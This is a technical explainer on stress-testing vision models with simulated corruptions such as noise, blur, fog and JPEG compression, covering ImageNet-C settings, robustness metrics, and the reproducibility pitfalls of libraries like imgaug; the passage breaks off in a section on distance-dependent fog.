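# Image augmentation and simulated visual disturbances as stress tests for vision models

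## What does it mean to stress-test a vision model with altered images?

A vision model is a computer program, nearly always a neural network today, that takes an image and outputs a description of it, such as the name of the main object or the outline of every car in a street. Developers train the model on a large set of labelled photographs and then count its mistakes on other photographs from the same source. If that source has no fog, dirty lenses or badly compressed video, the count gives little information about how the model will handle them. Testers therefore simulate these conditions by altering the test photographs with software, then count the mistakes again using the original labels. *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift* (Qiu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) uses the word "stress-test" for this kind of testing, in which it applies noise,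 blur, simulated weather and other disturbances, each at five strengths, to the inputs of models that combine images with text.

Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, used software to add fog to photographs from Cityscapes, a collection of driving scenes from clear daytime weather. Annotators had assigned the pixels in these scenes to classes such as road, car and person. An estimate of the scene's distance from the camera at each pixel determined how much the added fog hid there. Each photograph and its foggy copy therefore show the same street at the same instant. The same researchers' later dataset, *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021), includes real fog. They drove around Switzerland with a camera behind the windscreen and picked out 1,000 images from foggy recordings, along with similar numbers from night, rain and snow.

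HRNet, a network that assigns a class to each pixel, scores 80.4 out of 100 on Cityscapes when trained on Cityscapes images. With the same training, it scores 38.4 on ACDC's fog images. The streets and the camera also differ between the two datasets, so fog alone doesn't explain the 42-point drop. When Sakaridis and colleagues trained HRNet on 1,600 ACDC images drawn from all four of that dataset's conditions, it scored 74.7 in fog. This suggests that most of the loss came from the mismatch between the training and test images, rather than from fog hiding the scene.

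### Distribution shift

Researchers usually describe that mismatch by treating a training set as a sample from a probability distribution $P_{\text{train}}(X,Y)$ over images $X$ and labels $Y$. The images that arrive in use come from a distribution $P_{\text{test}}(X,Y)$. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) explains that when the two distributions are the same and the sample is large, the model's average error on the sample approximates its true average error, so reducing the first also reduces the second. This argument no longer holds when the distributions differ. Researchers call the difference a distribution shift. Data from the training distribution is called in-distribution, and all other data is called out-of-distribution.

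A joint distribution splits into two factors, $P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)$: how often each kind of image occurs, and which label goes with it. Under covariate shift only the first factor changes:

$$P_{\text{train}}(X) \neq P_{\text{test}}(X), \qquad P_{\text{train}}(Y\mid X) = P_{\text{test}}(Y\mid X).$$

Fog makes an image of a car paler, but the image still shows a car. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a model trained on daytime images and then used at night. They also list more ordinary changes, such as a camera that has begun to blur or more rain than the designers planned for.

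Semantic shift means that new kinds of object appear. In Tamang and colleagues' example, a model that learned to tell dogs from cats receives an image of a fox, and neither of its two possible answers is right. The best the model can do is decline to answer. Measuring that takes a different sort of test from the one used for covariate shift, where a correct answer exists and a tester can check the model's answer against it.

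Researchers use these terms more loosely than these definitions suggest. Tamang and colleagues count any change in $P(Y\mid X)$ as semantic shift, while *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reserves the term for classes absent from training. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) study a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They classify changes in weather, lighting and sensor characteristics as covariate shift, and new classes, new attributes of known classes and odd interactions between objects as semantic shift. Real changes of setting often bring both kinds of shift at once. A car built for American roads and exported to Britain, an example from Hodge and colleagues, encounters different weather and different vehicles.

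Altering a photograph is a way to produce covariate shift on purpose. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume that a function $h$ changes the image so that the distribution of $h(X)$ differs from that of $X$, while the label stays the same. A careless edit can violate the assumption about the label. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) notes that too much shearing or shifting can push the key features out of the frame, and that flips and rotations are harmful in datasets where orientation matters. A mirrored "turn left" sign, for example, no longer matches its label. In thick fog, the label may still be true of the street even though nothing in the image supports it any longer. ACDC's annotators faced this problem with real weather. When they could not make out a region, they consulted the video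 and a clear-weather picture of the same place, and recorded which pixels had needed this help.

### Augmentation, corruption, adversarial perturbation and natural shift

Software edits images for several purposes, and the vocabulary follows the purpose more than the code.

Augmentation is a training technique in which a program flips, crops, blurs or recolours the training images, usually at random, so that the model learns from more varied images than the original set contains. The labels must still match the edited images, so if the program rotates a picture of a cyclist, the box around the cyclist must move too. imgaug, a Python library for such edits, transforms boxes, keypoints and segmentation maps together with the image.

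A corruption is a fixed type of degradation, such as motion blur, that a tester applies to test images at a numbered severity, usually 1 to 5. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied fifteen corruptions to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and called the result ImageNet-C. They asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, and the PyPI page for *imagecorruptions-imaug*, a package containing a version of the code, repeats the request. A model trained on the test's own blur may learn to handle that blur and no other. The software doesn't enforce the rule. imgaug includes wrappers for the same corruption functions, so one function can serve as augmentation in a training script and as a corruption in a test.

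An adversarial perturbation is a change tailored to make one particular model fail, generally within a limit so tight that a person would not notice it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) find such changes by computing how the model's loss (the numerical penalty for a wrong answer) responds to each pixel value. They nudge every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, pull the result back inside the limit, and repeat.

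*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls a shift synthetic if it comes from altering existing images to test robustness, and natural if the test set contains only unmodified images. All the altered images described here are therefore synthetic shifts, including the foggy copy of a Cityscapes photograph, while the ACDC photograph is a natural one. The paper's natural shifts include a set of new photographs that other researchers collected by repeating the procedure behind the ImageNet test set.

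### Average case and worst case

Corruptions and adversarial perturbations lead to two different definitions of robustness. Let $f$ be a classifier and $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution of clean images $x$ with their labels $y$. Clean accuracy is the probability $\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(x)=y)$. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as the same probability after a corruption $c$ has altered the image, averaged over a set $C$ of corruptions:

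$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big].$$

In principle the average weights each corruption by how often it occurs in the world. In practice ImageNet-C gives its fifteen types equal weight, so a score on it describes performance on the designers' list, and it may fit a given camera's actual troubles well or badly. (The published score, mean corruption error, also divides by a reference model's errors.)

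Adversarial robustness replaces the average with a minimum. Hendrycks and Dietterich write it as

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big),$$

where $\delta$ is a pattern of changes to the pixel values and $b$ a small budget for its size. Read literally, this picks one $\delta$ and adds it to every image. The more common definition, which Mądry and colleagues use, lets the attacker choose afresh for each image. In their notation the developer looks for model parameters $\theta$ that solve

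$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

with $L$ the loss and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of permitted changes. Because the maximum sits inside the expectation, an image counts as safe only if the model withstands every change in $\mathcal{S}$.

A model's measured accuracy can depend heavily on how the alterations are chosen. In a hypothetical test of 100 images under 100 alterations, suppose the model gets image 1 wrong only under alteration 1, image 2 wrong only under alteration 2, and so on. Its average-case accuracy is 99%, and so is its accuracy under the worst single alteration for the whole set. If an adversary can pick the alteration for each image, accuracy is zero. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, propose a definition between the average case and this worst case, which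 counts an image as correct if the model errs on no more than a chosen fraction of the alterations. At a tolerance of 1%, the model in the example would score 100%.

The choice between these definitions depends on which disturbances are the concern. Weather and lens wear are not chosen to fool the model, so average performance is the more natural measure for them, although an average can hide one condition under which the model is useless. Success on one measure does not guarantee success on the other. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), training against adversarial perturbations helped with blur, but under the most severe change of contrast the adversarially trained model was right 55% of the time, compared with 85% for the ordinary model.

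### Why testers alter images instead of collecting them

Altering existing images saves the most work on labeling, because the original labels can be reused. Labeling one ACDC image took 3.3 hours on average, or about 13,000 hours for all 4,006 images. For 550 images in the simulated-fog version of Cityscapes, Sakaridis and colleagues kept the original detailed labels unchanged. Reusing labels is especially simple when a corruption leaves every object in place, so the wrappers in imgaug change only the image.

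Altered images also permit a controlled comparison. If a model's output differs between a clear photograph and its foggy copy, the edit caused the difference, because nothing else has changed. A tester can then raise the severity step by step to find where the model begins to fail. Without such pairs, it is hard to isolate a cause, as the HRNet scores above show. Even ACDC's clear-weather counterparts, which the researchers recorded along the same routes and matched by GPS, show other traffic and a slightly different viewpoint.

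Altered images are also useful because real images of some conditions are scarce. Sakaridis and colleagues found only 23 foggy images among the 10,000 with pixel labels in BDD100K, a large driving dataset. Hodge and colleagues note that for safety-critical systems, certain data may be too expensive or too dangerous to collect at all. Software can generate as many images of these conditions as a test needs.

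These advantages matter only if the altered image can stand in for the real condition. In 2017, Sakaridis and colleagues wrote that their foggy images "can act as good proxies" if the program has accurate information about how much light gets through the fog at each pixel. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) goes further and concludes that researchers need not photograph such conditions. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) reports a high correlation on average but also cases where the substitution fails. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic shifts predicted robustness to natural ones weakly at best.

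### Tasks and measures

A tester needs a score to compare a model's performance before and after an alteration, and the score depends on the task. In classification, the model gives one label to the whole image, and accuracy is the share of images labeled correctly.

An object detector is a model that draws a box around each object in an image, labels it and assigns a confidence value. A shift detector is a different kind of program, one that signals when incoming images differ from the training data. Segmentation here means assigning a class to every pixel.

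Both tasks use intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover. Two equal square boxes, one shifted sideways by half its width, have an IoU of one third. For segmentation, testers compute each class's IoU over all the test pixels, then average across classes to get the mean intersection over union (mIoU), the measure used for the HRNet scores.

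Mean average precision (mAP) is the usual score for object detectors. A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and its IoU with a real object not already matched to another box passes a threshold, often 0.5. As the tester accepts boxes with lower confidence, recall (the share of real objects found) rises, and precision (the share of accepted boxes that are correct) tends to fall. For each class, average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is the mean over all classes. Some benchmarks also average over several IoU thresholds.

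Shift detectors usually score how unusual an image is. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen shifted image scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

The Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Researchers use it to check synthetic tests against real ones, pairing each model's scores on the two tests. It does not depend on the overall level of the scores. If every model scored exactly 20 points lower in real fog than in software fog, the correlation would be 1. A high value therefore supports using altered images to choose between models, but not to predict how well the chosen model will do on the road.

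## Which disturbances can be simulated by editing pixels?

A digital colour photograph is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. Software can simulate a disturbance if someone can specify how it changes those numbers. This is easy for heavy file compression but harder for fog, because fog's effect depends on distances, which the grid doesn't contain. Rule-based simulation edits the photograph as a flat picture, without accounting for the scene's layout. ImageNet-C uses this approach for all its disturbances, while other methods estimate distances, render individual raindrops or use an image-generating model to redraw the scene.

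Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying each of fifteen corruptions at five severities to the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, producing 3.75 million altered images. Where they could, they also varied the corruption randomly within a severity. For example, each photograph gets its own fog pattern. The settings below come from an adapted copy of their code in YAMLE, a machine-learning software package, and apply to full-size ImageNet images with pixel values scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness).

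| Corruption | Main setting | Severity 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | standard deviation | 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26, 0.38 |
| Shot noise | photon count at full brightness | 60, 25, 12, 5, 3 |
| Impulse noise | share of values replaced | 0.03, 0.06, 0.09, 0.17, 0.27 |
| Defocus blur | disc radius, in pixels | 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| Glass blur | largest pixel displacement | 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 |
| Motion blur | spread along the line, in pixels | 3, 5, 8, 12, 15 |
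| Zoom blur | largest enlargement (approximate) | 1.10, 1.15, 1.20, 1.25, 1.30 |
| Snow | weight of the original colours | 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.65, 0.55 |
| Frost | weight of the frost picture | 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.75 |
| Fog | fog strength | 1.5, 2, 2.5, 2.5, 3 |
| Brightness | amount added | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 |
| Contrast | factor | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 |
| Elastic distortion | displacement multiplier, in image widths | 2, 2, 0.05, 0.07, 0.12 |
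| Pixelation | reduced size | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.25 |
| JPEG compression | quality setting | 25, 18, 15, 10, 7 |

A severity level only marks a setting's place in a chosen list, so severity 3 blur and severity 3 noise are not necessarily equally strong. The settings also change with image size. On 32-pixel images, severity 5 Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.10, which is milder than severity 2 on full-size images.

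### Noise

Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to every value in the grid:

$$x' = \operatorname{clip}(x + \varepsilon), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2),$$

where clip replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. Hendrycks and Dietterich associate it with low light.

Shot noise comes from light itself, which arrives in discrete photons. The program treats each pixel value as an expected photon count, draws a random count and scales it back:

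$$x' = \operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{Poisson}(\lambda x)}{\lambda}\right).$$

Before clipping, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{x/\lambda}$, so the noise grows with brightness and black pixels stay black. For a mid-grey pixel ($x = 0.5$), the standard deviation is about 0.09 at severity 1 and about 0.41 at severity 5, where a fully bright pixel yields three photons on average.

Impulse noise sets a random subset of an image's colour values to 0 or 1. Because it changes individual values rather than whole pixels, it scatters coloured specks across the image. Bit errors can cause this kind of damage.

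All three formulas work on a finished photograph. In a real camera, noise enters at the sensor, and the camera then sharpens, smooths and compresses the image. That processing spreads one pixel's error to its neighbours, so real noise in a finished file usually looks blotchier than the independent specks in the benchmark.

### Blur

Most blurs replace each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. The grid of weights $k$ is called a kernel, and its weights add up to 1:

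$$x'(i,j) = \sum_{u,v} k(u,v)\, x(i+u,\, j+v).$$

The shape of the kernel determines the type of blur. An out-of-focus lens spreads a point of light into a disc, so defocus blur uses a disc of equal weights with slightly softened edges. For motion blur, the weights lie along a line, as if the camera had moved during the exposure. YAMLE's version uses lines 21 to 41 pixels long at random angles, with more weight near the middle.

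Zoom blur imitates a camera moving rapidly towards an object. A program makes a series of copies of the image, each enlarged slightly more than the last, crops them to the original size and averages them with the original. The centre stays fairly sharp while the edges streak outwards.

Glass blur imitates frosted glass by smoothing the image, swapping pixels with randomly chosen near neighbours, and smoothing again. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found that it acts more like noise than like a blur for the training methods they compared, probably because of the swapping.

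Blurring an image with a single kernel can imitate a slight turn of the camera, which smears the whole picture in roughly the same way. It works less well when the blur varies across the picture. A cyclist crossing in front of a parked car blurs while the car stays sharp, and a lens that is out of focus for a nearby face may be in focus for the building behind it.

### Snow, frost and fog

For snow, the program fills a grid with random numbers, enlarges it so that the specks become flakes, and sets everything below a threshold to zero. It then smears the flakes into streaks with motion blur. Next, it blends the photograph with a bleached version of itself and adds the flakes twice, the second time rotated by 180 degrees. The flakes never pass behind objects or settle on the ground.

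Simulated frost is a weighted sum of the photograph and a random crop from a picture of ice crystals. It imitates ice on the lens or on a window in front of it. Blending suits frost better than snow because ice on the glass lies in front of the entire scene. But the frost pictures offer little variety. YAMLE's code lists six but draws a random index from only five, so it never uses the last one.

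The fog function starts with a cloud texture $F$, whose values run from 0 to 1. The diamond-square algorithm makes this texture by repeatedly filling in the midpoints of a grid with the average of four neighbouring points plus a random offset. The offsets shrink as the grid becomes finer. At higher severities they shrink more slowly, which leaves the fog with more fine detail. The program then computes

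$$x' = (x + tF)\,\frac{m}{m+t},$$

where $t$ is the fog strength and $m$ is the largest value in the photograph.

If a photograph has at least one fully bright value, $m = 1$, and the formula multiplies every difference between the original pixels by $1/(1+t)$. This factor is 0.4 at severity 1 and 0.25 at severity 5. The weakest fog therefore reduces contrast as much as the weakest setting of the contrast corruption, and also adds a cloud pattern. The fog's thickness varies randomly across the frame instead of increasing with distance, so a near car may fade more than the hills behind it.

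### Brightness, contrast and image files

The brightness corruption converts each pixel to hue, saturation and value (the largest of its red, green and blue numbers), adds a constant to the value, and converts the pixel back. A pixel of (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) has a value of 0.4, so adding 0.3 turns it into (0.35, 0.7, 0.7). Hendrycks and Dietterich link this corruption to changing daylight, but all five severities make the image brighter. The only effect of dusk or night that any of the fifteen corruptions imitates is the noise that comes with low light.

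To reduce contrast, the program moves every value towards the mean $\mu$ of its colour channel:

$$x' = \mu + c\,(x - \mu).$$

At severity 5, where $c = 0.05$, the difference between pure black and pure white in an ordinary image file shrinks from 255 brightness steps to about 13. Low contrast can result from dull lighting or from an object whose colour resembles its background.

Elastic distortion moves pixels instead of changing their colours. The program draws a random horizontal and vertical shift for every pixel, smooths these shifts so that neighbouring pixels move together, and scales them by the displacement multiplier. It also skews the whole image slightly. At severities 1 and 2, the smoothing is wider and the skew is larger, so the whole picture leans and bends. From severity 3 up, the skew is smaller and the distortion is local. At severity 5, a typical pixel in an image 224 pixels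 wide moves by about two pixels along each axis. Hendrycks and Dietterich name no physical cause for elastic distortion.

Pixelation shrinks the image and enlarges it again without smoothing. At severity 5, it shrinks a 224-pixel-wide image to 56 pixels wide, so each remaining pixel becomes a four-by-four block when the image is enlarged. Enlarging a low-resolution image produces the same effect.

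The program applies real JPEG compression by saving the image as a low-quality JPEG and opening it again. JPEG divides a picture into small blocks, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. Lower quality means coarser rounding, which removes fine detail and makes the block edges visible. Of the fifteen corruptions, this one is the closest to its real-world counterpart, at least for systems that receive JPEG files.

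### A worked example

Take a greyscale image of nine pixels with a vertical edge between a dark area and a bright one:

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.8 \\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.8 \\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Gaussian noise at severity 3 has $\sigma = 0.18$. Suppose the random number generator produces the multiples of $\sigma$ shown in $Z$. Adding $0.18\,Z$ and clipping gives the noisy image:

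$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -1.5 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 1.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P_{\text{noise}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.29 & 0 & 0.80 \\ 0.38 & 0.20 & 1 \\ 0.11 & 0.29 & 0.62 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Two values left the permitted range ($-0.07$ and $1.07$), and clipping brought them back to 0 and 1.

The contrast corruption at severity 1 has $c = 0.4$. The mean of $P$ is 0.4, so the dark pixels become $0.4 + 0.4 \times (-0.2) = 0.32$ and the bright ones become $0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.56$. The edge stays in the same place, but the step across it shrinks from 0.6 to 0.24.

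A short horizontal kernel with weights ¼, ½ and ¼ can simulate motion blur, with the outermost pixels repeated beyond the border. It changes each row from (0.20, 0.20, 0.80) to (0.20, 0.35, 0.65), turning the sharp edge into a ramp.

When a test combines two corruptions, their order matters. Adding noise and then blurring changes the middle row to (0.335, 0.445, 0.80), while blurring first and then adding the same noise changes it to (0.38, 0.35, 0.92). Blurring averages neighbouring errors, and this kernel reduces the standard deviation of unclipped noise by about 39%. Blur followed by noise is more realistic for a camera, because the blur happens while light is reaching the sensor and much of the noise arises as the sensor records it.

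### Geometric changes and occlusion

Except for elastic distortion, the corruptions in ImageNet-C leave objects where they are. ImageNet-P, a companion dataset by Hendrycks and Dietterich, also has images that gradually shift, rotate, tilt or change scale over sequences of more than 30 frames.

Most simple geometric edits are affine transformations, which send a point $(u,v)$ to

$$\begin{pmatrix} u' \\ v' \end{pmatrix} = A \begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \end{pmatrix} + b.$$

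The matrix $A$ rotates, scales or shears the picture, and $b$ shifts it. Programs usually calculate where each pixel of the new image came from in the original and interpolate between the nearest original pixels. Some new pixels, such as those in the corners after a rotation, come from points outside the original, and the program fills them with a plain colour or a reflection of the picture.

Rotating an image imitates a tilted camera quite well. It is harder to imitate a photographer stepping sideways, because near objects then move further across the frame than distant ones, and parts of the background come into view that the original photograph did not record.

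Occlusion, where something hides part of the scene, can be simulated with the spatter corruption, one of four extras outside the main fifteen, which imitates drops on the lens. YAMLE's code paints irregular blobs of pale turquoise water at severities 1 to 3 and brown mud at 4 and 5, so going from 3 to 4 changes the substance as well as the amount.

Cutout also hides pixels, but it replaces rectangles with a flat intensity, random colours or noise, and the result isn't meant to look like dirt or a passing pedestrian. imgaug's Jigsaw operation, which cuts the image into rectangular cells and swaps some neighbours, isn't meant to resemble a real obstruction either.

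### Imitating a condition or only making the image hard

Spatter and Cutout can lower a model's accuracy by the same amount, but the results mean different things. An error on a spattered image suggests that the model has a problem with dirty lenses, provided that the blobs resemble real dirt. An error on an image with a missing rectangle shows that the model relied on the missing part, but nobody knows how often such rectangles will appear in real camera images.

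Mintun and colleagues built a benchmark of corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C. They wrote 30 new ones, including sparkles, checkerboards that cover parts of the picture, and concentric sine waves. They compared corruptions by the average change each made to the values in a trained classifier's last hidden layer. They then selected ten that were far from ImageNet-C's corruptions by this measure and about as difficult overall. An ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, misclassified 58.1% of images under ImageNet-C's corruptions and 57.7% under the new ones.

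Concentric sine waves were the hardest of the ten corruptions for this model, with an error of 84.7%, but few cameras will ever record them. Difficulty is therefore no evidence that a corruption is realistic, and testers who want to predict performance in the field need another reason to choose one. The strangeness of the sine waves is useful for testing whether a model can handle unfamiliar images, because developers are unlikely to have prepared for them.

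An image operation that isn't meant to imitate a visual disturbance can still resemble one that is. Mintun and colleagues point out that overlaid, sideways-shifted copies of an image look like motion blur, and that solarizing an image, which inverts its bright values, inserts bright pixels much as impulse noise does. These resemblances matter when a developer trains a model on the first kind of operation and tests it on the second.

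### How imgaug works

imgaug treats each operation as an object with settings and lets the user combine these objects into a pipeline. A setting can be a fixed number or a probability distribution. For example, a blur strength of (0, 3.0) tells the program to draw a new value between 0 and 3 for each image, with all values equally likely. A list of values means that the program picks one of them. Users can also specify normal, Poisson or other distributions and limit their range.

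A simple pipeline in the library's documentation crops 1 to 16 pixels from each side, mirrors half of the images and then blurs each image by a random amount. The library can also apply an operation to only some images, choose one operation from a group, or shuffle the order of operations. A heavier example in the documentation applies at most five operations from a long list to each image, because applying all of them would often be far too strong.

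imgaug keeps labels aligned by reusing the random values it drew for the image, so if it rotates a photograph by 12 degrees, it rotates the segmentation map by the same amount. When it resizes a map, it uses the nearest pixel's class instead of an average. If road is class 1 and car is class 3, averaging would create a strip of class 2 along the boundary. When it crops an image, it removes half as many pixels from each side of a map that has half the image's resolution.

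Boxes cause more trouble because they have to stay upright. If a program turns a square box by 45 degrees and draws a new upright box around its corners, the new box has twice the area, even though the object has not grown. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of imgaug*, which reproduces the project's release notes, includes a warning that rotation-like operations can give unintuitive boxes. Version 0.4.0 also fixed two bugs in the affine operation that could misalign images and labels, which would make a correct model look wrong in a test.

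The same version added an operation that draws rain over the image. Users can also restrict an effect to part of the image, for example by fading clouds in towards the top. The sky is usually there, so this lets a 2D edit roughly follow the layout of the scene.

imgaug's wrappers for the standard corruptions are in a module called imgcorruptlike, which covers the fifteen main ones and the four extras. They call imagecorruptions, a package derived from Hendrycks and Dietterich's code. The documentation of imgaug promises outputs identical to those of imagecorruptions. The default severity is the range from 1 to 5, so a tester who forgets to set it gets a random mixture of strengths. The module's elastic distortion refuses batches that contain boxes or maps, because it can't move them with the image. imgaug has a different elastic operation for that purpose.

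### Which libraries are still maintained?

The latest release of imgaug, version 0.4.0, came out on 5 February 2020, according to piwheels' *imgaug*, a list of the library's releases. PyPI, the main index of Python packages, also offers 0.4.0. Snyk's *imgaug*, an automated health report from a software-security company, lists the project's maintenance as "Inactive", with 289 open issues and no commits for six years. A project called imaug republishes imgaug's code, including the imgcorruptlike module.

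The library still works for existing tests, but its last release targeted Python 3.8 and NumPy 1.18, so those tests are best run in a software environment with versions from that period. A maintained library is safer for a new project.

Albumentations offers similar operations, including *MotionBlur*, which simulates camera shake or a moving object using a line-shaped kernel with adjustable angle and direction. By default the kernel is 3 to 7 pixels long, compared with at least 21 in YAMLE's version of ImageNet-C. A model that copes with Albumentations' default blur may therefore still fail at ImageNet-C's lowest severity. Albumentations' website now advertises a commercial licence for production use, so companies need to check the terms.

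torchvision is the image library that accompanies PyTorch, a framework for building neural networks. It includes common colour and geometric changes, and its newer transforms can update boxes and masks as well. Kornia performs its operations directly on PyTorch's arrays. Kornia's *2D intensity transforms* documents a ColorJitter operation that follows torchvision's formulas for brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, though Kornia's developers no longer actively maintain it and recommend their own ColorJiggle instead.

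Another tester would need an operation's formula as well as its name, because operations with the same name can do different things. torchvision's brightness change multiplies each value by a factor, so black stays black, while ImageNet-C's adds a constant, which turns black into grey. To change contrast, torchvision blends the image with the mean of its greyscale version, so the image fades towards neutral grey as contrast falls. ImageNet-C uses a separate mean for each colour channel, so the image fades towards its own average colour.

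TorchUncertainty, a PyTorch library, is an alternative to imgaug that provides the benchmark's noise, blur and weather corruptions at five severities.

### Repeating a test

Most corruptions use random numbers. A program can reproduce them by fixing the seed, the value from which its random number generator starts. The functions in YAMLE have no seed setting and draw from a generator that the whole program shares, so fixing the seed at the start is not enough if the images arrive in a different order or another part of the program also draws random numbers. But resetting the seed before every image gives all images of the same size the same noise pattern.

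The seed makes little difference to the overall score on a large test set. With 50,000 images and independent noise on each, scores from two different seeds would typically differ by about 0.3 percentage points or less. On 500 images, the difference could easily reach three points. Developers also need the exact image to study a particular failure.

An image's file format can greatly affect a model's measured accuracy. ImageNet-C's published images are lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has some compression damage. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* compares these files with corruptions computed in memory. A classifier trained on noisy images was 57% accurate when severity 5 Gaussian noise was added in memory, but only 10% on the published files, although a person can hardly see the difference.

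The choice also affects comparisons between models. Averaged over the five severities of Gaussian noise, the noise-trained classifier scored 67.5% and the ordinary one 40.3% when the noise was added in memory. On the published files, they scored 40.3% and 36.6%, so the lead shrank from 27 points to less than four. The noise-trained model had apparently learned to handle uncompressed noise specifically.

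In the benchmark's README, which Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)* reproduces, Hendrycks and Dietterich strongly prefer the published files because everyone then tests on exactly the same images. This makes scores comparable, but it also adds compression to every corruption. Mintun and colleagues computed their corruptions in memory, and note that this can change results, especially for corruptions with fine detail. Scores from the two procedures therefore should not be compared directly.

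Resizing causes a similar problem. If a program adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.18 and then halves the image's width and height by averaging blocks of four pixels, the standard deviation falls to 0.09, ignoring clipping. This reduces severity 3 to roughly severity 1. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, offers a regenerated version of ImageNet-C with fixed randomness. Version 3.1.0 of this dataset corrected the file encoding and the order of cropping and resizing, so results from the initial release may not match later ones.

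A software update can change a test even if the tester's code stays the same. Before version 0.4.0 of imgaug, the CoarseDropout operation did nothing unless the user specified a strength. Since then, the same line of code has removed parts of the image. An earlier release, 0.3.0, switched to a new NumPy interface for random numbers, so an old seed may no longer produce the same images.

Implementations also differ because some functions were rewritten. The developers of imagecorruptions replaced the original motion blur, which needed an external image-processing program, with their own Python version. imgaug's stated guarantee of identical outputs therefore applies to imagecorruptions, not to the published ImageNet-C files. YAMLE's motion blur is also a rewrite. A comment in its code describes the kernel as horizontal, but the next line fills the kernel's middle column, so the smear is vertical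 before the random tilt. The snow function uses the same kernel, so its flakes streak closer to sideways than downwards.

YAMLE's frost and fog functions both stop the program at 224 pixels, the standard ImageNet size. The frost function raises an error because it has no resizing rule for large images, and the fog function fails because it only accepts widths that are powers of two.

The most reliable way to repeat a test is to store the altered images in a lossless format, along with the code and library versions that produced them. If storage is limited, a tester can save the randomly chosen settings instead of the images. In Kornia, a user can pass the settings from one run back to the same operation and get an identical output.

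## How realistic are simulated fog, rain, snow and darkness?

Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, but a uniform grey layer fades a car ten metres away as much as a church tower at the end of the street. Real rain wets the road, which then reflects brake lights and sky, and real snow settles on roofs, parked cars and lane markings. At night, most of the light comes from headlights, street lamps and windows, but a darkened daytime photograph shows the lamps off and still has shadows cast by the sun. In poor light, a camera also exposes for longer or amplifies the signal, which brightens the picture but adds blur or noise.

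Rule-based simulation leaves out most of this. Geometry-aware simulation adds some of it using each pixel's distance from the camera or a 3D model of the scene. In generative simulation, an image-generating model redraws the photograph based on what it has learned about how wet or snowy streets look.

### Fog that thickens with distance

Fog scatters some of the light travelling from an object to the camera, and it also scatters daylight into the camera's view. The standard formula, which Sakaridis and colleagues used to make Foggy Cityscapes, combines the two effects:

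$$I(x) = R(x)\,e^{-\beta d(x)} + L\left(1 - e^{-\beta d(x)}\right).$$

Here $R(x)$ is the light from the clear scene at pixel $x$, $d(x)$ is the distance to the scene in metres, and $L$ is the airlight, the colour of the fog. The attenuation coefficient $\beta$ sets the fog's thickness. The factor $e^{-\beta d}$ is the share of the scene's light that gets through.

Take $\beta = 0.01$ and an airlight of 0.9, and place a dark car (brightness 0.2) and a pale van (0.7) first near the camera and then far away:

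| Distance | Light that gets through | Dark car | Pale van | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 100% | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 10 m | 90% | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| 200 m | 14% | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.07 |

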